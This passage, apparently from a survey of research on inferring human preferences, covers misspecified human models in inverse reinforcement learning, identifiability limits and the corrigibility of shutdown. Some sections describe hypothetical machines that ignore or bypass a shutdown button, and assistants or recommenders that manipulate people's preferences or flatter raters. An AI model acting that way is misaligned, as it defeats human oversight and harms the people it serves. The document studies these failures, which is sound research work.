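The method can therefore fail to detect a missing feature that is correlated with a known one, and it can wrongly identify an ordinary human habit as a missing feature. More demonstrations helped with both problems.

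In a second study, twelve other people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. The robot compared the force of each push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. A mostly sideways push, for example, was an inefficient way to bring the cup nearer the table, so the robot treated it as a sign that the person wanted something else and learned less from it. When people corrected something outside its features, such as the angle of the cup, this robot ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted than one that learned from every push. When they corrected one of its known features, the two robots did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but did not feel that the robot understood them better or did the task better. The robot could not have learned from their pushes to hold the cup upright,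 since it had no feature for that, but it avoided learning something false instead.

These were motion-planning tasks with only a few features. Bobu and colleagues say that a robot, especially one with many hypotheses, may still explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong goals and treat the rest as noise. It would then take much more varied input from the person to reveal the problem.

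Statisticians have a related tool, the *posterior predictive check*, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. In the hotel example, a price-minded traveller with a β of 1 would book the central hotel at least twice in twenty trips about 24% of the time, so the two central bookings look ordinary. Ten or more in 100 trips would happen only about 2% of the time and might raise suspicion. The problem would be obvious after a few trips if the assistant checked how often she booked hotels with steps, but it doesn't record steps. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses such checks on statistical programs written by language models, and proves that they catch an error if it shows up in the chosen statistic. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) adds that when a model fails such a check, the result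 may give little guidance on how to build a better one.

### Asking about the features on the list

Recent work on robots has concentrated on a narrower problem, in which the robot's list includes the right feature but the person has not taught that feature well. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people cannot attend to everything at once. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, and the robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that she does.

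Their robot measures how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. The demonstrator was probably controlling the distance to the laptop if it hardly changes, and probably wasn't if it changes a lot. The robot compares the variation with simulations of demonstrators who do and don't care about that feature. It then tells her in words which features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. With these explanations, people gave more informative demonstrations, and the robot recovered the reward better than with random questions or unrequested demonstrations.

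The robot has to compare every subset of its features, so the work grows exponentially with their number. To keep the comparison manageable, Merker and colleagues use a language model to pick out the features that are likely to matter. But if the language model wrongly leaves out a feature, the robot is unlikely ever to ask about it. In the hotel example, if the language model left out entrances as irrelevant to a booking, the assistant would be little better off than when it started.

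In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), the same researchers replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, in which the robot shows two motions and the person picks the one she prefers. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about badly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. In simulations, it did 13.0% better on average than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In a study with twelve people, both this starting point and an explanation of what to look at improved the learned reward. However, the researchers had specified which feature was badly taught, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify it.

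Errors in that diagnosis affect which questions the robot asks. When the simulated robot wrongly decided that a feature had been badly taught, it discarded correct information and performed worse until it had received enough answers to replace it. The explanations also made people attend only to the named features, so the robot learned nothing about how to weigh these against the others. With one badly taught feature, its performance rose at first and later declined. Neither robot can ask about a feature that is not on its list.

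### What a machine should do when nothing fits

When a machine detects that it cannot explain a person's behavior, Milli and colleagues have it obey her from then on. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the response depend on the robot's job. A robot working jointly with someone might stop and ask her what she means, while one carrying out a task near her might ignore corrections it cannot explain.

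Ignoring corrections the machine can't explain is sensible when it is carrying a coffee cup, where an unexplained push may well be an accident, but ignoring a shutdown order would be a disaster. Suppose Carey's faulty machine used the same method to estimate how noisy the person was. Her order to take the safe action makes no sense under either of its hypotheses, so it would conclude that she was very noisy and fall back on its prior, under which the risky action is worth 28 and the safe one 1. It would ignore her as before, but now because it had judged her to be noisy. A high noise estimate is a useful warning only if the designers have decided in advance to give more control to a person whose behavior the machine can't explain, and Carey's example of the two confused actions shows that the warning may never come.

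Carey, whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, therefore wants shutdown to depend on as little of the machine as possible. Some part must work for a button to work at all, but it shouldn't depend on there being no serious error in the prior, the reward function or the way the machine classifies its actions. He proposes a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands, with code that programmers could ideally verify rigorously. It would have to meet three conditions, even when much of the rest of the system is wrong:

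- The module can override the machine's actions.
- The machine has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The machine has some small incentive to keep it.

Verifying the module's code would establish only the first of these conditions. The other two concern the goals of the rest of the machine. In Carey's games, the faulty machine was hard-coded to obey the button but still bypassed it whenever that served its goals. Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe a system that meets all three conditions within the assistance-game framework, but the paper does not construct one.

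## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

Even if the machine's list of possible goals includes the true one, the machine may not be able to identify it. Several goals on the list may predict exactly the same behaviour, and further observation cannot distinguish between them. This happens even with a perfectly rational person. If she is not rational, the machine also has to work out which of her actions were mistakes, and her behaviour alone doesn't reveal that.

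### Rewards that fit a rational person equally well

Suppose the traveller never errs and books the Ring Road instead of the Central. The Ring Road is worth 3 + 6θ to her and the Central 9 − 6θ, so the assistant learns only that θ is at least 0.5. It would learn nothing more from a hundred identical bookings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, because all actions are equally good under it.

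Mistakes can narrow the set of θ values that fit her choices. If she books the Ring Road 95% of the time and the assistant knows that her noise level, β, is 1, only θ = 0.75 fits. But if it doesn't know β, then θ = 1 with β = 2 fits just as well. The Ring Road would then be worth 6 points more to her than the Central, rather than 3, but with twice the noise she would still book it 95% of the time.

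When decisions take several steps, another ambiguity remains even if the machine knows β. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the traveller books a hotel on Monday and stays there on Tuesday. One reward function gives her 0 for booking and 10 for staying, and another gives her 9 for booking and 0 for staying. Both are worth 9 on Monday, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. The two functions differ by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Here Φ is 10 while she holds an unused booking and 0 otherwise. Over a whole trip the additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever she does. Shaping therefore never changes which action is best, or how likely a noisily rational person is to choose it.

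*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping, combined with multiplying every reward by a positive number, corresponds exactly to rescaling the total reward and adding a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the theorem that, when people are noisily rational, expert behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can also differ freely on anything the expert has zero probability of doing or reaching. Some ambiguity remains even when the machine correctly models a person's bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people whose impatience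 makes their plans shift over time, and shows that their behaviour fixes the reward only up to a matching form of shaping.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the machine does with the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition. Two reward functions are equivalent for a data source if they would produce the same data, and the ambiguity is harmless for a given use if equivalent functions always give the same result in that use. For example, knowing that θ is above 0.5 is enough to choose between the Ring Road and the Central, but not to compare the Ring Road with a hotel that scores 7 for cheapness and 6 for closeness, because that hotel is better for her whenever θ is below 0.6.

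Shaping becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a new hotel cancels half its bookings. Booking it is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to the traveller, so she would rather sleep at a friend's flat, which is worth 6. An assistant that has attached 9 points to the act of booking will still book the hotel. It could have ruled out that reward function if it had seen her turn down an unreliable hotel. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for noisily rational people, observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity.

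### When she may be making mistakes

Observing the person in more environments does not help if the machine also has to learn how she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her *planner*, a function that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair is *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π.

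Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a machine already knows a person's policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, and how the world responds to her actions. The machine still cannot tell what she wants, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R, there is a planner (a function that maps rewards to policies) that ignores its input and always returns π. They call the proof trivial, and connect the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

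Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build:

- **Full rationality with a made-to-fit reward.** The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The planner is *greedy*, which means it always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **No preferences.** The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner returns π whatever the reward.
- **Reversed preferences with reversed planning.** The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

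The traveller prefers the Central, but the booking site shows a "last room" banner beside the Ring Road hotel, and she hurriedly books that one. The table gives five explanations of her booking and, for each, the hotel a machine would choose for her if it accepted that explanation.

| Explanation | Her planner | Her reward | The machine books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Picks the best hotel unless a banner hurries her | Central 1, Ring Road 0 | Central |
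| Full rationality | Picks the highest reward | Ring Road 1, Central 0 | Ring Road |
| No preferences | Books the Ring Road regardless | 0 for both | Either |
| Reversed | Picks the lowest reward | Ring Road −1, Central 0 | Central |
| Intended, reversed | Picks the worst hotel unless a banner hurries her | Central −1, Ring Road 0 | Ring Road |

A machine that accepts the reversed explanation avoids whatever she would choose, so it picks the right hotel only by luck. If the machine also sees her book the Central on a site without banners, all five explanations still fit her behaviour. The made-to-fit reward then gives 1 to the Ring Road when there is a banner and 1 to the Central when there isn't. A machine that accepts this reward copies her choices, including her mistakes.

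Choosing with this much ignorance can lead to a large loss. *Regret* is the difference between the reward from the best policy and the reward from the chosen one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an existing theorem that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret. If each hotel can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the worst regret is 2, for booking a hotel worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the machine's expected regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

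### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same preference does not rule out the made-to-fit reward, even though that reward looks contrived.

The complexity of a planner-reward pair is the length of the shortest program that describes it in some programming language L. A program that contains the simplest compatible pair can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs, for example one whose planner is "return π whatever the reward". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward turns any pair into its reverse, so the reverse is also at most slightly more complex.

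The exact result depends on a constant c, the number of extra symbols that counts as a small difference. Armstrong and Mindermann call L *c-reasonable* if none of these four conversions ever lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c. If L is c-reasonable, they prove two things:

- Each of the three degenerate pairs is within c of the shortest pair compatible with her policy.
- Any compatible pair (p, R) is within c of its reverse (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R.

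The theorem does not guarantee that L is c-reasonable for a small c. In a language designed so that the symbol "0" stands for the intended pair, that pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, but argue that ordinary languages can express all four conversions briefly. Pairs whose complexities are within c of each other also need not be equally probable. If each extra binary digit halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of ten digits makes one pair about 1,000 times as likely as the other. But the complexity measure does not ensure that the difference favours the intended pair, and her behaviour cannot reverse it, because both pairs predict that behaviour perfectly.

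Three arguments support the conjecture that the intended pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. First, an intended pair has to specify the size of every bias, which can vary with the situation. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, the intended pair depends on judgements that vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person depending on the order of questions. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour, but haven't found one. These arguments are plausible, but the second result doesn't need them, because even if the intended pair were the simplest, its reverse would be almost as simple.

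Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A penalty for slow programs doesn't rule out the no-preferences pair, which is almost as short and fast as π itself. A penalty on the reward function alone favours that same pair, and a penalty on the planner alone favours the greedy one. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a pair could meet this requirement by encoding the behaviour in the planner for half of all situations and in the reward function for the rest.

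### Christiano's version of the problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already made a less formal version of this argument in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

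Christiano argues that a machine that only has to match an expert can imitate her, so a more accurate model of her behaviour is always better. But a machine that acted on perfect predictions of the traveller's behaviour would fall for the banner whenever she would. To do better than the person it learns from, a machine needs a model of her mistakes to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard, so the error model, he writes, "isn't an afterthought".

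We can't learn the error model from data in the usual way, because an inaccurate account of a person's mistakes can score just as well at predicting her actions as an accurate one. Christiano also doubts that there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising. The most likely candidate is reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company.

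One reader replied that when a person's preference is unclear, a machine could default to protecting her ability to act for herself, even if she ends up with less of what she wants. The machine would then have to infer less about her preferences, but behaviour also doesn't show that her agency should come first, so someone still has to decide that.

### What the extra assumptions might be

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that people's preferences are unknowable. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

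The noisy-rationality formula is one such assumption. It excludes the no-preferences and reversed planners by assuming that a person more often picks what is better for her. It also excludes the intended explanation of the banner, because it doesn't allow for errors that always go in the same direction. A weaker assumption is that she is approximately rational, with the form of her errors left open. A designer could instead assume that she plans in the same way across similar tasks, or that her goals in some tasks are obvious.

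The process that produces behaviour is another source of evidence about what people want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a full house at poker and has to call or fold. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, and both are consistent with Alice being rational. Reading the algorithm in her head would show whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to know what the parts of the algorithm stand for, which is hard to establish in a human brain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that watching her play other hands would convince most people that they knew her goal,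 but only because they already make many normative assumptions.

### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two such assumptions. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. A machine that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing and delete the paper so that he can write it again.

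Researchers simulated twelve demonstrators moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, one gave in to nearby temptations, one guarded against them, one looked only a short way ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers trained a neural network to copy the demonstrator's planner, then worked backwards through it to infer the reward. One method learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The other method, which used no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

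The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum, averaged over the twelve demonstrators:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is perfect | 67.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from a perfect planner, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
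| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the biases therefore beat assuming the wrong ones, provided the method had known rewards or started near rationality. The method in the last row had neither, but it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do on new grids. With the perfect demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves, against 63.6% for the same method started from a perfect planner. It earned the same 2.6% with every demonstrator, which suggests that the learned planner accounted for all of the behaviour and the learned reward function for none of it. Christiano had described this failure, as had Armstrong and Mindermann.

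Shah and colleagues considered their findings mixed because the neural network planned only approximately. An exact planner that assumed a perfect demonstrator recovered 98.1% of the reward when the demonstrator was perfect, while the learned planners recovered less than 90%. The exact planner also beat the learned ones on biased demonstrators that made no random errors, but it scored only 8.7% on the noisily rational one, so its advantage depended on the absence of noise. Each demonstrator was a program that planned the same way on every grid. Shah and colleagues call such consistency a strong assumption for people, who may have different biases in different tasks.

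A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can reach one of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist heads for the larger reward, so a machine that knows she is an optimist can learn her preference. A machine that wrongly assumed she was rational would be misled. How much such an error distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of error.

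### Preferences that the machine can change

The argument so far assumes that the person's reward function never changes. Armstrong and Mindermann show how their problem gets worse if it can change. A policy covers every situation, including those in which somebody has manipulated her. Suppose that after months of advertising she buys a product she used to dislike. Her behaviour fits a rational person who now wants the product, but it fits equally well a person who still doesn't want it and has lost control of her choices.

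A machine that is uncertain between these explanations can gain by manipulating her. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10. After the manipulation, her life would be worth 200 by her new preferences and 9 by her old ones, and the machine gives the new ones a 1% chance of being genuine. It then expects 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91, so it manipulates her. It can also choose which preferences to instil, so it can look for ones that are very easy to satisfy.

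Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, give the general model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward function is fixed. In their *dynamic reward* version, the person's θ, which here covers her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences, can change from step to step, and the machine's actions can affect it. The same event can then be good by one θ and bad by another. If no single policy is best by every θ she could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

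In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate this at −100 at first, but exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. Doing nothing scores 0. If the system is scored by Bob's rating at each moment, showing him the theories gives a total of 0 after two steps and 100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the person's average rating per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the system always has an incentive to bring the change about over a long enough period.

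The hotel assistant can face the same incentive. Suppose the traveller is location-minded, with θ = 0.25, but usually only the Ring Road has rooms. Each stay is worth 4.5 to her. If the assistant made her price-minded, with θ = 0.75, each stay would be worth 7.5. Suppose it could do this by sending her alarming articles about debt, and the annoyance took 6 points from her in total. By the third trip, an assistant scored by her current satisfaction would have a higher total than if it had left her preferences alone. By her original preferences, she would only have lost 6 points. Letting her overrule the assistant's bookings would not protect her, because by then she would approve them. The off-switch theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the machine's actions leave U unchanged.

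Scoring the assistant differently removes this incentive but creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each moment | The machine makes her easier to please |
| The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the machine has even more reason to change her |
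| The person as she was at the start | The machine may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have been without the machine | The machine has no reason to help her improve on that course, and may still push her off it |
| The person at each moment, but the machine must not alter how her preferences develop | Often the machine may only do nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the machine is less capable |
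| One version of her that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing its goals can still change her |
| Every version of her she could become, none of which may lose by the machine's presence | Often the machine may only do nothing |

Even in the third row, which looks safest, a machine that serves only her initial preferences can gain by changing them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write and keeps him at it, even after he comes to rate every step at −10.

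Similar incentives may already exist. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems trained on clicks to the first row, and the usual way of training language models on people's ratings to the second. People rate a response after it has affected them, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding information. The correspondences are approximate, and the examples are deliberately small. The examples prove that each way of scoring can fail, but not how often it does.

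Carroll and colleagues proposed the last row themselves. It allows a machine to influence a person, as a tutor or therapist would, if every version of her would rate the result at least as highly as what would have happened without the machine. That baseline is hard to establish for a system that people use every day. For Bob, only doing nothing passes the test, and they suggest that designers in that position should ask whether to build the system at all. None of the difficulty in Bob's case comes from uncertainty about him, because in the model the machine knows every reward function he could have and exactly what would bring each one about.

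## How far a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward

Designers can improve the noisy-rationality formula with findings from psychology, or learn a model of how people choose from data as Shah and colleagues did, but some error will always remain. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the Oxford computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate explain that this misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate human model gives a mostly accurate reward, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. Researchers have proved results that support each possibility, and the results differ mainly in how a large error is defined.

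### Good predictions from a wrong goal

Steinhardt and Evans warned in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a machine can predict people's actions well and still be wrong about what they want. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. She loses 1 point for doing it and later earns a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day she delays. The machine has to infer R from whether she works or relaxes each day. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

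Steinhardt and Evans gave the machine two human models. The usual one treats Alice as optimal apart from random noise. With this model, the machine was very confident after six days that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the task, the machine attributed her whole record to a high noise level, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. The other model also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. With that model, the machine never became confident that she didn't care.

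Choosing the human model that predicts best does not reliably solve the problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work correctly predicts her behavior on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would make it less accurate than the first model. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of how she works might reveal the goal, but they doubt that the model that includes it will always predict better in practice.

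### A worst case and an average case

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a limit on the error in the human model also limits the error in the inferred reward. They infer the reward by picking the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ, and the model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's.

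Their Theorem 2 shows that even a very small error in the human model can badly distort the inferred reward. For any problem with a continuous range of actions, any human model, any finite set of demonstrations and any limit on the model error, however small, there is a person who stays within that limit in every situation and for every θ, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The demonstrations are not unlikely behavior for her in the obvious sense, since each observed action is the one to which she gives the highest probability density.

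In an example adapted from the paper, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the best number for her is θ, which is close to 0. She has a quirk that makes numbers within a tiny interval around 0.99 a billion times as likely as they would otherwise be. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the machine's model, which leaves out the quirk, still describes her almost perfectly. But the machine happens to see one of those rare choices, 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1.

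Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the proof has to place the person's quirk at exactly the actions the machine observed and because those actions may be unrepresentative of what she usually does. In the example, further choices would soon correct the machine's estimate, since nearly all of them would come from the rest of the range and fit a θ near 0.

Theorem 3 is the good news. It requires the policies to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. Such a curve has a single peak, so an action that has become less attractive as θ rises cannot become more attractive again. The theorem then says

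expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × error of the human model.

Here the model error is an average over the situations the person actually encounters, at her true θ, so it is smaller than the worst-case error in Theorem 2.

With unlimited data, the machine chooses the θ that fits best. The true θ falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the model error, so the chosen θ can fit better than the true one by at most that amount. Strong log-concavity means that if the true θ is at distance d from the chosen one, it fits worse by at least cd²/2. Therefore cd²/2 cannot exceed the model error, which gives the bound. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this argument needs it only for the model, which designers can inspect.

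The bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the hotel assistant assumes a β of 1 and allows any θ from 0 to 1, while the traveller has a θ of 0.75 and a β of 2. She books the Ring Road over the Central 82% of the time, and the assistant infers that θ is 0.625, a squared error of about 0.016. Here c is about 0.36 and the model error about 0.12, so the theorem allows a squared error of up to 0.68. Even the worst possible guess, θ = 0, would have a squared error of only 0.56. Because the theorem bounds the squared distance, designers also have to cut the model error to a quarter to halve the distance it allows.

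Log-concavity can fail in simple problems too. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A noisily rational person's probability of moving up therefore falls and then rises as θ grows.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues then tested whether realistic biases cause the kind of failure in Theorem 2. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer square worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of slipping at each move. The machine had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. As either bias increased, the error in the inferred value grew gradually.

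They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was from simulated demonstrators who misjudged how much power a sideways move needs, or who had not finished learning the game.

For the last test, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people and trained one policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed near-optimal play inferred the wrong position for the landing pad. The researchers then changed the machine's human model in steps from near-optimal play to the imitation policy, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved.

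These results are encouraging, but they come from easy conditions. The unknown reward was a single number in every experiment. The human data were pooled into one policy, and the machine's model moved in a straight line towards that policy and ended at exactly the right answer. Researchers who improve a model of real people don't know the right answer, and an improvement in one respect may leave an error in another.

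### Which errors each human model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study a machine that has unlimited data and knows a person's policy exactly, but has the wrong model of how the policy arises from her reward. They use two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, while the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The paper covers the perfectly rational model, the noisily rational model and the *maximum causal entropy* model, in which a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random.

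| Model the machine assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None, and even a correct model does not reveal the ranking |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the randomness bonus |

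The noisily rational model can therefore be quite wrong about people and still meet the weaker standard. Suppose a traveller books the better of two hotels 60% of the time, whether it is slightly better or far better. Her choices don't fit the formula, but the assistant still learns which hotel she prefers. It does not learn how much she prefers it, because with β at 1 it infers an advantage of 0.4 points from any 60% booking rate. If a "last room" banner makes her book the worse hotel more often than not, the assistant gets even the order wrong.

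The table assumes that the machine knows how the world responds to the person's actions and how strongly she discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either removes the guarantee for nearly every natural human model. In 2022 they still expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct reward, but left the question to later work.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. For any model whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, they proved that an error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a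 distance of at least 0.5, which they call very large.

In the Monday booking described earlier, the traveller gets 10 for her stay on Tuesday, which makes the trip worth 9 to her on Monday at her discount rate γ of 0.9. An assistant that assumes a γ of 0.89 needs a reward function that makes the trip worth 9 at that rate. One such function gives her 899 for booking, −1,000 for staying and an even larger loss for leaving the room unused. The trip is then worth 899 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 9. At her real rate, the same function makes the trip worth 899 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −1, so staying at home scores higher than going. Rewards that nearly cancel in this way can be as large as we like, so even a tiny error in γ can outweigh everything she cares about.

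Errors in the discount rate are hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, and much of the behavioural evidence suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate. They proved the same result for any error in the machine's beliefs about how actions change the world.

Another of their theorems covers errors of any kind. If a human model is continuous, meaning that a small change in the reward changes behaviour only slightly, then some pairs of very different reward functions lead to almost identical behaviour. Both the noisily rational and the maximum causal entropy models are continuous. If the real person departs even slightly from such a model, the machine can therefore mistake one reward function in such a pair for the other.

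### Why the results point in different directions

A traveller with a θ of 0.501 is almost indifferent between the Ring Road and the Central. If she is noisily rational with a β of 1, she books the Ring Road 50.3% of the time. If a small habit lowers this to 49.7%, the assistant infers a θ of 0.499. The error is 0.000004 by the measure that Hong and colleagues use. By Skalse and Abate's measure, applied to a one-off choice between these hotels, the error is 1, the largest possible, because the assistant ranks them in the wrong order. If it books the Central for her, she loses 0.012 points.

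Skalse and Abate object to squared distance because it depends on scale. Reversing the sign of a reward function that is close to zero everywhere produces only a small distance, even though it reverses every preference. Doubling a reward function can produce a large distance without changing any decision. As the traveller's example shows, however, their own measure treats a mistake about a trivial preference as seriously as one about a strong preference.

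The two groups also make different assumptions:

| | Theorem 3 of Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What the data reveal | A single best-fitting θ | Often many reward functions that fit equally well |
| Which rewards are possible | Rewards of limited size, described by θ | For the discount result, every reward function |
| What the result covers | The average error for a person with the true θ | The worst error over all the reward functions |

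The booking example works only if rewards can vary as widely as the right-hand column allows. If the designers had ruled out rewards beyond 10 points in either direction, an error of 0.01 in γ could change the value of Tuesday's stay by at most 0.1 points. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their 2022 paper that such restrictions can remove the bad cases. For example, a wrong discount rate does no harm if the machine considers only reward functions that reward a single step. Their theorems show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the behaviour, but not how often a learning algorithm would choose it.

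Improving the human model is therefore not enough to restore a general guarantee, because the bad cases exist for any error above zero. Designers also have to limit the goals the machine considers. That brings back the danger in Carey's games, where the machine had too few hypotheses to detect its mistake. Hong and colleagues also concede that their bound on the error in θ does not limit how badly a machine may perform in a new environment, because some environments amplify small errors in the reward.

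### When the machine is wrong about the options

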